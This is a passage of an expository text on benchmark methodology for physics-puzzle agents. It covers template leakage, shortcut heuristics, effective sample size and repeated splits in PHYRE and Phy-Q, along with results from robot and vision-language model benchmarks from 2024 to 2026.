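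Two similar templates can make a good test. In template 9.2, the bird has to fly through the lower of two openings because it is wider, while in 9.4 the upper opening is wider. An agent that learned to aim for the lower opening would pass 9.2 and fail 9.4. Similarity is a problem only when a habit that works on the training template also works on the test template.

Researchers have had the same problem when training programs to translate English questions into queries in SQL, a standard database language. Many questions lead to the same query apart from the names in it. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) points out that the data was usually split by question, so a query in the test set had often appeared in training with different names and a differently worded question.

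To find out how much this mattered, they built a simple program that can only pick a query from the training set and fill in the names. On a dataset of students' questions about courses, it answered 80% of the test questions correctly, more than any neural network they tried. They then split the data again so that no query appeared on both sides. The simple program necessarily scored 0%, and the best neural network scored 2%. On a flight-booking dataset, the best network fell only from 51% to 32%, so it had learned something about building new queries.

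Even the new split let some near-duplicates through. A query for the rivers that cross Florida has the same structure as one for the cities in Alabama, but the two use different tables, so they counted as different queries. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) describes a stricter split that also ignores table and column names. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes another option, which is to hold out whole databases.

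Anyone who divides physics puzzles into templates has to make a similar choice about which differences count. If the size of the pig doesn't count, templates 6.2 and 6.5 become a single template. If the kind of surface and the pig's position don't count either, all six bouncing templates would be nearly identical, leaving no distinct template to hold out.

### Actions that work on both sides

Templates that look quite different can still share a solution. This is how PHYRE's memorizing agent beat random placement on unseen one-ball templates without using the picture. In Bakhtin and colleagues' results, it did so on all ten folds, by 1.6 to 11.4 points.

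On average scores, PHYRE's fixed list of placements captures (18.5 − 13.0) / (36.8 − 13.0), or 23%, of the DQN's advantage over random placement. The DQN could have gained that part of its score by repeating common placements, though it may not have. With two balls, the list barely beat random placement on AUCCESS and solved slightly fewer tasks than random placement within ten attempts. PHYRE's check for master solutions can't find placements that work across templates, because it is applied to one template at a time.

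The memorizing agent is a useful baseline, but its score of 2.4 on familiar templates needs an explanation before anyone relies on that result. It scored between 2.0 and 2.9 on every fold, so one failed run can't be the cause. AUCCESS gives about half its weight to attempts 10 to 100, so a score of 2.4 means the agent had solved less than 5% of the tasks on average over those attempts. The random agent had already solved 7.7% by its tenth attempt.

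An agent that used the wrong template's ranking, or tried the right ranking's placements from worst to best, could produce numbers like these. On unseen templates, the agent uses one ranking for every task, so it can't mix up templates. It also clearly isn't trying the worst placements first. That makes the 18.5 more trustworthy. The instructions for the PHYRE code include a command that trains the memorizing agent on a chosen fold, so researchers can rerun it.

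An agent that repeats a familiar action can score far higher than this when the test tasks are close to the training tasks. LIBERO is a popular benchmark for models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start. Models succeeded on more than 90% of these test tasks.

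Zhou and colleagues then changed the tasks. In one, the robot was supposed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. It made almost the same movements even when the instruction was a string of random letters. When they moved the objects or changed the task, most success rates fell close to zero.

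Models still had this problem in November 2026. *PREM* (2026) reports that π0.5, a pretrained robot model, succeeded 96.9% of the time on the standard tasks but 25.7% of the time when the objects were in new positions. A new method raised the 25.7% to 43.1%. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the same model succeeded 96.4% of the time when only the wording of the instruction changed and 26.0% when the task changed. The 96.4% is weak evidence that the model understood the instructions, because rewording would not affect a model that ignores them. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes failures in which a robot ignored the instruction for a changed task and carried out the one it had trained on.

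### Cues that mark the right answer

An agent may be able to pick the right object by a feature that has nothing to do with the physics. Phy-Q's shape-difference scenario has four templates, and in each the player has to choose between objects of different shapes:

| Template | Use | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | Training | Triangle | Circle |
| 10.2 | Training | Circle | Square |
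| 10.3 | Test | Circle | Square |
| 10.4 | Test | Triangle | Square |

The two training templates are enough to teach an agent to prefer triangles to circles and circles to squares. That order of preference also gives the right choice in both test templates. The agent would still have to hit the object and ignore any distractors, but it wouldn't need to know that circles roll or that a triangle's edge can reach the pig. A single template in which the square was the right choice would show whether the agent was relying on this order.

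Colour could work the same way. Xue and colleagues describe the right block in template 7.5, from the relative-weight scenario, simply as the brown one. Blocks of different materials have different densities, so an agent can legitimately use colour to judge weight. But if the brown block were also the right one in every training template, the agent could choose it without considering weight. The game's symbolic output lists the colour of every object, so it would be easy to check whether the training templates have this pattern.

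Other cues reveal which kind of puzzle the agent is facing. In Phy-Q, birds with special powers appear only in the manoeuvring scenario, and each task's file name contains its scenario and template numbers. Neither cue helps the published agents, because each trained on a single scenario. Both could help an agent that trains on all 15 scenarios and has to work out which rule applies, and the file names could help any agent that can read them.

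Information about the test can also get into an agent's input by accident. LIBERO-Plus, another modified version of LIBERO, contains 10,030 variants of the original tasks. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that in 8,493 of these variants, the released software added the settings of the modification, such as the camera angle, to the robot's instructions. The extra text hurt performance, and one model's success rate rose by 19.3 points with the correct instructions. But a model trained on instructions with the same kind of text could have used it to recognize the modification.

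### Tuning on the test templates

Developers can also learn from the test templates. If they train several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best test score, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose four versions would all pass 12% of the tasks in the long run, but their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the four will score about 14% on average.

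Bakhtin and colleagues discourage this in PHYRE and provide the validation sets for such choices. They also think that agents containing PHYRE's own simulator or many hand-written rules about its puzzles violate the spirit of the benchmark. The physics in such an agent comes from its developers.

A template that one of the ten folds holds out for testing is usually available for training or validation in another. A developer who picks one design by comparing validation results across all ten folds has therefore used templates that other folds test on. Choosing settings separately for each fold avoids this, but that is harder to do for an agent's overall design, which developers tend to settle once.

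In Phy-Q, Xue and colleagues tried four variations on the basic DQN with each type of input and reported only the best one for each. They don't say whether they compared the variations on the test templates. If they did, the reported 12% and 10% for the two DQNs are probably slightly too high. That wouldn't change their conclusion, since both agents did badly, but the same practice could make a future agent look better than other agents when it isn't.

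### Learning during the test

PHYRE allows an agent to keep learning while it takes the test. Bakhtin and colleagues built such versions of the DQN and the memorizing agent. After each test task, whether or not it succeeded, the DQN trained a little more on the results of its attempts and then used the updated network for the next task. The memorizing agent moved placements up or down its list. These are their AUCCESS scores on unseen templates:

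| Agent | One ball, no updates | One ball, with updates | Two balls, no updates | Two balls, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized list | 18.5 | 22.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| DQN | 36.8 | 56.2 | 23.2 | 39.6 |

With one ball, the updates closed almost half of the gap between the DQN's scores on unseen and familiar templates. They raised its score on every fold, by 2.4 to 26.5 points. On familiar templates, the DQN did best without the updates.

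This can reasonably be called leakage. A test fold contains 500 tasks from only five templates, so the agent gets about 100 tasks from each. By the 50th task from a template, it may have made as many as 4,900 attempts on that template, which is then effectively no longer unseen. The agent could be fitting a new heuristic to each layout, as it did in training. The memorizing agent never looks at the scene, so it certainly learned no physics, yet its score still rose by 4.3 points.

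The way PHYRE counts attempts also makes agents that keep learning during the test look more efficient than they are. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent scored on how many tasks it solves within one attempt, for example, may already have learned from up to 100 attempts on each earlier task. An agent limited to one attempt per task would have much less to learn from. They accepted this because otherwise they would have had to rerun the whole test for every number of attempts from 1 to 100.

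On the other hand, the updates break none of PHYRE's rules. The agent receives all the test tasks at once and may choose their order, and Bakhtin and colleagues suggest starting with the easy ones. The agent never sees a solution that it didn't find itself, and each failed attempt lowers the score it can get on that task. People learn from their mistakes on a new kind of puzzle, and it would be odd to forbid this in a benchmark meant to reward fast learning. An agent that understands some physics should need fewer attempts to master a new layout, so its rate of improvement is informative.

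The DQN gained 19.4 points and the memorizing agent 4.3, but this difference is weak evidence that the DQN learned more about the physics. The DQN took the scene as input, so it could learn to favor different actions in each of the five templates, while the memorizing agent had one list of actions for all of them.

Updating an agent during testing is a legitimate way to measure how fast it adapts to new puzzles. But when the aim is to find out whether the agent learned a rule in training, updating is leakage, because the test gradually turns into a within-template test. Researchers can prevent this by resetting the agent to its trained state after each task, so that it can still learn from failed attempts at that task but can't carry anything over to the next one.

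Researchers could also leave the updates on and report the agent's results separately for the first task from each template, the second, and so on. If the agent does no better on the first tasks than an agent without updates, its whole gain over that agent comes from practice on the test templates. Each fold has only five first tasks, so researchers would need to repeat the test many times with the tasks in a different order.

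### Auditing a split

Researchers can look for shared solutions before they train an agent. For each training template *i*, they try every available action on its tasks and keep the one that solves the most. They then try this action on each test template *j* and record the percentage of tasks it solves there. The results form a matrix with a row for each training template and a column for each test template. Here is an invented example for Phy-Q's bouncing scenario, where the actions are the 180 release angles:

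| Release angle | Tasks solved in its own template | Solved in 6.4 | Solved in 6.5 | Solved in 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 6.1 | 62% | 18% | 2% | 5% |
| Best for 6.2 | 55% | 3% | 48% | 1% |
| Best for 6.3 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| Average of all 180 angles | | 4% | 3% | 3% |

The last row shows how easy each test template is to solve by luck. Without it, a high number could mean only that almost any angle works. The best angle for template 6.2 stands out because it solves 48% of template 6.5, while the average angle solves only 3%.

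Suppose an agent trained on templates 6.1 to 6.3 passes 20% of the tasks in 6.4, 60% in 6.5 and 10% in 6.6, for an average of 30%. An agent that could use only the three angles in the matrix, and happened to use the best one for each test template, would pass 18%, 48% and 9%, for an average of 25%. An agent could therefore get most of the trained agent's score without learning a physical rule. Without template 6.5, the trained agent's average drops to 15% and the fixed-angle agent's to 13.5%.

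In PHYRE, the same matrix would use ball placements. Bakhtin and colleagues planned to release the simulated outcomes they used to train the DQN, and a researcher could use those to fill in the matrix without running the simulator. With 100,000 placements per task, the one that does best on a template will do so partly by luck, so it would be fairer to choose it on half of the template's tasks and measure it on the other half.

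The matrix finds only fixed actions, but an agent could also learn to adjust its action to the layout without learning the physical rule. A nearest-neighbour baseline can catch some of these cases. For each test task, it finds the most similar training task and repeats an action that solved it. Tasks could count as similar if their pictures match closely, or if objects of the same type are in nearly the same places. Like the program that could only reuse old SQL queries, this baseline cannot work out a new solution, so any task it passes can be solved without one. If it passes 20% of the test tasks, an agent that passes 22% has given very little evidence that it learned the rule.

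The result depends on how the researcher measures similarity, and trying many measures on the test templates would be another way of tuning on them. It would be better to choose the measure using only the training templates, holding out each in turn. Habits such as preferring triangles need their own short programs, because the nearest training task may have its triangle somewhere else.

When these checks find a suspicious pair, researchers can redo the split with both templates on the same side. For bouncing, the simplest way is to move 6.5 into training and test only on 6.4 and 6.6. If an agent's average then falls sharply, as in the invented example, 6.5 accounted for much of its score. But 6.5 might just be an easier template, so this comparison can't identify leakage on its own.

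A more direct experiment keeps 6.5 in the test and changes the training, so the difficulty of the test stays the same. One copy of the agent trains on 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3, and another trains on the same number of tasks from 6.1, 6.3 and 6.4. If the first copy passes the test far more often, it learned something from 6.2 that it could use on 6.5.

The agent may still have learned the rule from template 6.2, the only training template in which the bird has to bounce upwards. Removing this near-duplicate takes away any shortcut it offered, but also the agent's only practice at upward bounces. A low entry for the pair in the matrix would make a memorized angle an unlikely explanation. If the entry is high, researchers could draw another upward-bouncing template in which the best angle from 6.2 fails, and test the first copy of the agent on it.

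## How many templates training and testing need

Phy-Q has between two and eight templates for each rule, or fewer if near-duplicates count as one. An agent trained on two or three templates may not need to learn the rule, because a few habits will solve every task it has seen. A score based on two or three test templates also depends heavily on which templates were chosen. A generator can produce any number of extra tasks, but someone has to draw each new template by hand.

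### Training on 6, 30 and 60 templates

The most direct experiment on the number of training templates used video models, which predict how a scene will continue. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built 70 templates in PHYRE's simulator, one for each way to choose four kinds of object from a list of eight, which includes a jar, a standing stick and a fixed bar. Each template also contains a red ball. They reserved 10 templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Each model received the first frame, with everything at rest, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video.

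The six templates were chosen so that together they include all 28 pairs that eight kinds of object can form. Each template contains six of these pairs. Even the model with the least training was therefore trained on every pair of objects in the test, though its training data lacked many groups of three or four.

Ten people then watched 100 generated videos, ten from each reserved template, and judged on first impression whether each one obeyed physical laws. The table gives the share they found implausible and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the generated videos pixel by pixel with the simulator's. A higher ratio means a closer match.

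| Model size (parameters) | Training templates | Training videos | Implausible, familiar templates | Implausible, unseen templates | Match, familiar | Match, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% | 32.8 | 25.5 |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% | 32.7 | 27.1 |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% | 32.4 | 27.3 |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% | 30.9 | 27.0 |

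On familiar templates, people found almost all the videos plausible, whichever model made them. On unseen templates, the larger model improved greatly with more training templates, mostly between 6 and 30. Model size also mattered, since the smaller model did worse with 60 templates than the larger one did with 30.

In the pixel comparison, the model trained on 60 templates still matched the simulator about 5 decibels worse on unseen templates than on familiar ones, or roughly three times the squared error. Many videos that looked plausible must therefore have differed from the simulator's output. For example, Kang and colleagues show that the model can be wrong about whether a ball fits through a gap when the ball and the gap differ in width by about a pixel.

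An error like that can decide whether a ball placement solves a PHYRE task. These models predict video but don't choose actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would play after training on 60 templates. The agent that Girdhar and colleagues built for PHYRE also made realistic predictions on unseen templates, but those predictions didn't improve its score on them.

### Variety or volume

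Each template had 100,000 videos, so the amount of data rose tenfold along with the number of templates. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations rather than just the volume of data, but their main experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They could have separated them by training one model on 100,000 videos from each of 6 templates and another on 10,000 videos from each of 60.

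Some evidence still suggests they are right. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the six-template model already produced plausible videos for its training templates, so it didn't seem to lack training or data on them.

Their simpler experiments, with a single ball moving at constant speed, do separate the effect of more varied training data from the effect of more data. In one, they increased the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos without widening the range of speeds and sizes. A 310-million-parameter model trained on the largest set had an average speed error of 0.012 inside that range and 0.427 outside it. For the 90-million-parameter model, the error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358 as the training set grew.

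In another experiment, they kept the training set at 200,000 videos but left out a middle range of speeds. When the gap was wide, balls that started at a middle speed drifted towards the fast or slow speeds in the training data. When they narrowed the gap, or added back some speeds from inside it, the model got most of the missing speeds right. The amount of data hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the greater variety of speeds.

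But training on more templates also makes the test templates less novel. Each of the 70 templates shares three of its four kinds of object with 16 others. Only ten templates were held out, so for each test template, at least seven of those 16 were in the 60-template training set. The six-template set could include at most 24 of the 56 possible groups of three kinds. Every model was tested on the same templates, but those templates were much closer to the 60-template training set than to the six-template one.

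### Copying the nearest example

This matters because the models seem to handle a new case by imitating the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Kang and colleagues call this *case-based generalization*.

Their evidence again comes from balls moving at constant speed. They trained one model only on videos of fast balls moving right, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images, in which the balls move left. They then showed both models the first three frames of a slow ball moving right. The first model tended to speed the ball up. The second sometimes made it reverse and move left, which violates the laws of motion but resembles the mirrored videos.

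Kang and colleagues also tested which features matter most in determining what a model treats as similar. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square and a red square into a red ball. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases. They compared other pairs of features in the same way and found that colour took priority, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

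The order doesn't always hold. When the shapes were a ball and a ring, a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model keeps whichever feature would take the most pixels to change. Turning a ring into a ball means filling in the middle, which changes more pixels than rounding off the corners of a square. The preference for size over velocity was also slight when they tested a continuous range of values rather than two extremes.

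If agents in Phy-Q matched cases in this order, they would do badly on rules that depend on shape, such as the rule that circular objects roll. That is speculation, because nobody has run this experiment on agents that act.

The models can, however, combine pieces of different videos. One model trained on scenes in which either a square moved or a ball bounced off a wall, but never both. It correctly generated a scene in which both happened at once. In a similar experiment, the training videos of bouncing contained no red ball, and when a red ball had to bounce in the test, it sometimes vanished. So the pieces the models combine remain tied to particular objects.

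Case-based generalization makes a rising score harder to interpret. A model that only imitates examples will also improve as training templates are added, because the nearest example gets closer to any given test. To distinguish it from a model that has learned a rule, researchers need some test templates that stay far from all the training templates as the training set grows.

### Agents that act

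Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, trained agents on a far larger variety of physics puzzles. Each level is a two-dimensional scene of circles and polygons, some joined together, and the agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. A program can build tens of millions of levels by adding parts at random, so they differ in design as well as arrangement. The agents trained for 5 billion interactions and were then tested on 74 hand-designed levels.

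Without any practice on those levels, the agents solved most of the small ones and some of the medium-sized ones. On the large ones, they improved only slowly and unevenly during training. In one level, a car has to back away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained on this level alone never reached the goal in a billion steps, while the general agent solved it about 5% of the time without having seen it. After a little practice, the general agent could solve it reliably. But general training turned failure into success like this on only 2 of the 74 levels.

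Most random levels are either trivial or impossible, so training on many of them wasn't enough. Matthews and colleagues had the agent regularly try 12,288 random levels and picked the 1,024 with the highest value of *p*(1 − *p*) for training, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a level. This value is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest for those it solves half the time. On the large levels, an agent trained without this selection did worse than one that acted at random.

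Kinetix has no scenarios, so success on a hand-made level doesn't show which physical rule an agent learned. Matthews and colleagues note that the random generator could in principle produce the hand-made levels.

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of variety more systematically in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. In their main game, an agent moves around a grid and combines objects to make a target object. They could separately vary the number of layouts, the objects used and the structure of the task, meaning which things have to be combined and in what order. They trained the agent on one set of tasks, switched it to a new set and measured how far its success rate dropped. Increasing any of the three kinds of variety brought the drop close to zero.

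In a second game, the agent pushes objects by bumping into them. When Seth and colleagues increased the number of training tasks with different objects from 1 to 1,000, the drop in performance when the objects changed shrank from about 95 percentage points to about 50.

They also trained agents on ten sets of grid tasks in a row, and the agents improved less from set to set when each set had more layouts and structures. With 16 layouts and 16 structures in each set, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 79% on the third set to 81% on the tenth. They found the same pattern in Kinetix, where the largest sets had 65,536 levels. This matters less for a held-out-template test in which training ends before the test begins, but it might affect agents that keep learning during the test, as PHYRE allows.

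None of these experiments shows how many training templates would be enough for Phy-Q, where agents train on one to four per scenario. Researchers could get some idea by training agents on one, two and three bouncing templates and comparing their scores on the same held-out bouncing templates. If scores are still rising at three, the agents may have failed because they had too few templates to learn from.

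### How much a test template is worth

A test set of 500 tasks sounds large, but tasks from one template aren't independent. If an agent can't solve the first 20 tasks from a template, it will probably fail most of the other 80 as well, so those 80 add little information. Statisticians account for this with the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise average:

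effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the number from each template, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same template. If *r* is 0, every task counts in full. If *r* is 1, an agent passes either all of a template's tasks or none of them, so each template counts as a single task.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each result has variance σ², the average of *n* independent results has variance σ²/*n*. But each result has covariance *r*σ² with the *m* − 1 others from its template, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the effective sample size.

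The next table assumes that *r* is 0.3. Its last column gives the standard error, a measure of the typical error due to chance, for an agent that passes half the tasks.

| Test set | Tasks | Effective sample size | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 templates, 100 tasks each | 200 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 5 templates, 10 tasks each | 50 | 13.5 | 14 |
| 5 templates, 100 tasks each | 500 | 16.3 | 12 |
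| 5 templates, 200 tasks each | 1,000 | 16.5 | 12 |
| 10 templates, 100 tasks each | 1,000 | 32.6 | 9 |

Doubling the number of templates doubles the effective sample size, but doubling the number of tasks per template barely increases it. Even with unlimited tasks per template, five templates can't give an effective sample size above 5/0.3, or about 17 independent tasks.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but PHYRE's published scores allow a rough check. The random agent's one-ball scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the ten within-template folds and 5.0 across the ten cross-template folds. Every within-template fold includes all 25 templates, so its scores vary mainly because tasks from the same template differ. With 500 test tasks per fold, the variance between such tasks is about 500 × 0.5², or 125. Scores on the cross-template folds also vary because each fold tests only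 five templates, so the variance between templates is about 5 × (5.0² − 0.5²), or 124. The correlation is the between-template share of the total variance, 124/(124 + 125), or about 0.5.

With that value, PHYRE's five test templates would provide only about as much information as 10 independent tasks. The estimate is crude, because it comes from ten folds that share templates, and a trained agent could have a different correlation. But it suggests 0.3 isn't too pessimistic.

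This uncertainty applies only to conclusions about templates outside the test. If researchers want to know only how well an agent does on templates 6.4, 6.5 and 6.6, 300 tasks will give a precise answer. But a claim that the agent has learned to bounce objects off surfaces also covers bouncing templates that nobody has designed yet, and the test includes only three bouncing templates as evidence for it.

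Ten of Phy-Q's 15 scenarios have two test templates, and adequate timing has only one, so the pass rate for a single scenario is very uncertain. If an agent passes half the tasks, a scenario would need about 8 test templates for a standard error of 10 percentage points, and about 31 for 5 points. The overall average is more reliable because Phy-Q's 34 test templates together give about as much precision as 111 independent tasks. Even so, each agent's average has a standard error of about 3 points, so the relational agent's 14% is hard to distinguish from the DQN's 12%.

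By the same calculation, the video models' 100 test videos, ten from each of ten unseen templates, are worth about 27 independent ones if *r* is 0.3. With 27, the fall in implausible videos from 67% to 18% is much too large to be chance, but the further fall from 18% to 10% could be due to chance.

### Repeating the split

On PHYRE, the choice of test templates changes the DQN's score even more than the random agent's. Bakhtin and colleagues report that on one-ball puzzles, the DQN's AUCCESS ranges from 19 to 46 across the ten cross-template folds, but only from 76 to 80 across the within-template folds. On two-ball puzzles, the cross-template range is 7 to 38 and the within-template range is 64 to 70. Each test has 500 tasks. Part of the spread comes from how hard the templates are to solve by luck, since the two one-ball folds where the DQN scores lowest are also the two where the random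 agent scores lowest.

For Phy-Q, Xue and colleagues could have used *repeated splits*, which means dividing the templates in several ways, training a new agent each time and averaging the results. A scenario with five templates can be split ten ways into three for training and two for testing. Running every split in the published proportions would take 220 training runs per type of agent for the whole benchmark, compared with 15 for the published test.

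Repeated splits make better use of the existing templates. Ten splits of five templates test each template four times, after different training each time, but the average still reflects only five templates. With *r* at 0.3, those five are equivalent to at most about 16 independent tasks, compared with 6.5 for the single published split. Treating the ten results as independent experiments would make the average look far more certain than it is.

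An option that needs fewer training runs is *leave-one-template-out*. The agent trains on all but one of a scenario's templates and is tested on the one left out, and this is repeated for each template. Phy-Q would need 75 training runs, one per template. Each agent also gets as many training templates as possible, for example four instead of three in a five-template scenario.

Leave-one-template-out testing scores each template separately, which can reveal an agent's habits. In the relative-height scenario, an agent that always aims at the tallest block would fail when template 8.4 is left out. If an agent fails that test but passes when each of the other three templates is left out, the results suggest it has this habit. An average over the four templates would not show which one it failed.

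The main drawback is that near-duplicate templates become more of a problem. When template 6.5 is left out, the very similar 6.2 is always in the training set. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out both together. They also can't compare the results directly with scores from the published split, because agents in this test have trained on more templates.

Repeating the training with different random starting values is also useful, but it doesn't replace any of this. It measures how much the score varies between training runs, but it doesn't measure how the agent would do on different test templates.

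### Comparing agents on the same templates

Researchers often want to know which of two agents is better, which takes fewer templates than measuring either agent's score precisely. When both agents are tested on the same folds, a fold with hard templates tends to lower both scores. A *paired comparison* removes much of this shared variation by using the difference between the agents' scores on each fold.

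For example, the one-ball DQN that keeps learning during the test scored between 37 and 69 on the ten cross-template folds. It scored higher than the ordinary DQN on every fold, though their ranges overlap. Bakhtin and colleagues compare agents with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether one agent has won most of the larger ones. If neither agent had an advantage, a given agent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten folds, well below their threshold of 1 in 100.

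A paired comparison can also detect a difference too small to matter much. On unseen two-ball templates, the memorized list scored about one point higher than random placement on average. It did better on nine of the ten folds and worse on the other by only 0.01 points. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about 1 time in 500. The list is therefore very probably better than random placement, but it is still very bad at solving the puzzles.

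These probabilities are too small because the Wilcoxon test assumes the folds are independent. Any two of PHYRE's cross-template folds share at least 15 of the 20 templates available for training and validation, and some of the test sets overlap too. An advantage on one template can therefore count as a win on several folds.

Researchers could compare agents on Phy-Q by pairing their pass rates on each of its 34 test templates, so that every template counts once. They can't pair results by fold because Phy-Q has only one split per scenario.

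## Testing pretrained models on unseen templates

Most of the learning agents in PHYRE and Phy-Q started with no knowledge of the games, so researchers knew which templates they had practised. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, have already been pretrained on huge collections of web pages, images and code. These may include PHYRE's puzzles, Phy-Q's level files or advice on playing Angry Birds. Holding out a template controls only what a model learns from later training on the puzzles, and many tests of these models involve no later training.

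### Results from late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 still often mispredict simple chain reactions. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on still pictures of scenes built from ramps, dominoes, seesaws, pendulums and similar parts. Someone in the picture pushes a ball, and the model must predict which people the moving objects will kill. The 854 scenes form 427 pairs. The two scenes in each pair differ slightly in one measurement, such as the width of a counterweight, and that difference decides whether one person survives. A model that gives the same answer for both scenes is right about that person exactly half the time.

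OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol did best on the full set. They were right about the deciding person in 75% of scenes, and about everyone in both scenes for roughly 40% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and 16% on the same two measures. On a smaller set of 124 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the deciding person in 69% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 71%. Ferrara didn't test people, so there are no human scores to compare these with.

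DominoBench tests only predictions, whereas *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models control simulated robots. Of its 100 main tasks, 34 resemble Angry Birds. In these, two robot arms operate a spring launcher with limited ammunition, and the target may be behind a pane of glass or reachable only by rolling an object or toppling a structure. With up to two attempts at each task, GPT-6-Astra succeeded 26% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 28%. GPT-6-Astra had access to simulator data, such as object positions, so it didn't have to rely on camera images alone.

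These low scores are weak evidence about how well the models understand physics. GPT-6-Astra succeeded in only 46% of the tasks that needed just a direct shot and little planning. Chen and colleagues also found that 89% of its failed attempts across all 100 tasks involved rules or limits that the instructions didn't fully disclose. In the launcher tasks, it often tilted the launcher past a limit or fired before an aiming cycle had finished.

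Neither benchmark divides its puzzles into training and test templates, so the scores show how well the models solve these puzzles, but not whether they learned a rule from one layout and applied it to another.

### What a held-out template still controls

A pretrained model could have met a test template in several ways, and some matter more than others:

- It may have seen the exact task with a working solution. Repeating that solution requires no physics.
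- It may have seen the template without a solution for this particular task. For example, Xue and colleagues describe how to solve nearly every Phy-Q template, and their descriptions are public.
- It may have read general advice for the game, such as to look for a weak point in a structure.
- It may know from ordinary text and pictures that balls roll and bounce.

The first two are leakage. The last is the kind of knowledge a physics puzzle is supposed to test, but if a model already has it, success on unseen templates doesn't show that the model learned the rule from the training templates. General advice falls somewhere between leakage and this kind of knowledge.

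A model that has seen a solution may still be unable to use it. It could learn from a description of template 6.5 to bounce the bird upwards off a lower surface, but the description doesn't include the release angle for each of the 100 tasks. A researcher may also have changed the controls, so that the model has to give the number of a grid cell instead of coordinates, which the original agent gave.

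Outsiders usually can't search a model's pretraining data, so they can't know what the data contains. But they can compare the model before and after training on some of the templates. Both versions have the same pretraining, so any gain on the held-out templates must come from the later training or from chance.

That gain may have little to do with the rule, because training also teaches a model how to format its answers, how the controls work and what to do after a failure. A second copy of the model, trained on the same number of tasks from a different scenario, would help to measure this. Here is an invented example for Phy-Q's bouncing scenario:

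| Training given to the same base model | Pass rate on templates 6.4 to 6.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Rolling tasks | 35% |
| Bouncing tasks from templates 6.1 to 6.3 | 45% |

Training on bouncing adds 25 points, but training on rolling adds 15, so at most 10 can be specific to bouncing. Those 10 might also come from a near-duplicate template or a shared release angle, so researchers would still need the checks for leakage between templates.

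Pretraining can also affect the size of the gain. If the base model learned how to solve template 6.4 in pretraining but doesn't normally use that ability, training on 6.1 to 6.3 might elicit it. The comparison would then overstate how much the model learned from training on those templates.

### DeepPHY

Xu and colleagues built DeepPHY by adapting six physics environments for vision-language models. They tested 17 models, all released by mid-2025, so the scores no longer show what the best models can do. The results are still useful because they include scores for random actions and, in three of the games, for a human player.

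Besides PHYRE and Angry Birds, DeepPHY contains I-PHYRE, Kinetix, the billiards simulator Pooltool and the mobile game Cut the Rope, in which the player cuts ropes to deliver candy to a small monster. The models chose from simplified actions, and most environments labelled the objects or laid a grid over the picture so that the models wouldn't have to locate things precisely. After a failed attempt, a model could see what it had tried before choosing again. In one version of the test it gave only an action, and in the other it also had to predict the action's effect.

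DeepPHY holds out no templates, because Xu and colleagues didn't train any of the models. For PHYRE, they pooled 500 tasks from the within-template test set with 500 from the cross-template test set. The difference between these sets depends on which templates an agent trained on, so it doesn't apply to a model that wasn't trained on any. A DeepPHY score on PHYRE is therefore neither a within-template nor a cross-template result.

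The best model on PHYRE, OpenAI's o3, solved 23% of the tasks within ten attempts, compared with 8% for random placement. PHYRE's original DQN solved 35% within ten attempts on unseen templates, but it had trained on other PHYRE puzzles and could choose from 10,000 placements. DeepPHY allowed only 125 placements, which may make some tasks unsolvable.

In Angry Birds, the human player passed 65% of the levels, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 35%, and random shooting passed 18%. In I-PHYRE, o3 solved 82% of the games within ten attempts, but random actions solved 63%, so o3's score is far less impressive than it looks on its own.

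Asking models for a prediction raised some scores and lowered others. Xu and colleagues found that models that correctly described what should happen often couldn't choose an action to make it happen. Correctly describing a bounce is therefore poor evidence that a model can use one to solve a task.

The models' play in Pooltool is a clear case of a special-purpose heuristic. GPT-4o-mini had a 100% success rate, but Xu and colleagues found that the models consistently hit the ball at full power along the most direct path to a pocket. They rarely used spin to control where the cue ball went next. The environment also didn't vary, and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers each time, so it could keep repeating a shot that happened to work.

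### Training on two games and testing on four

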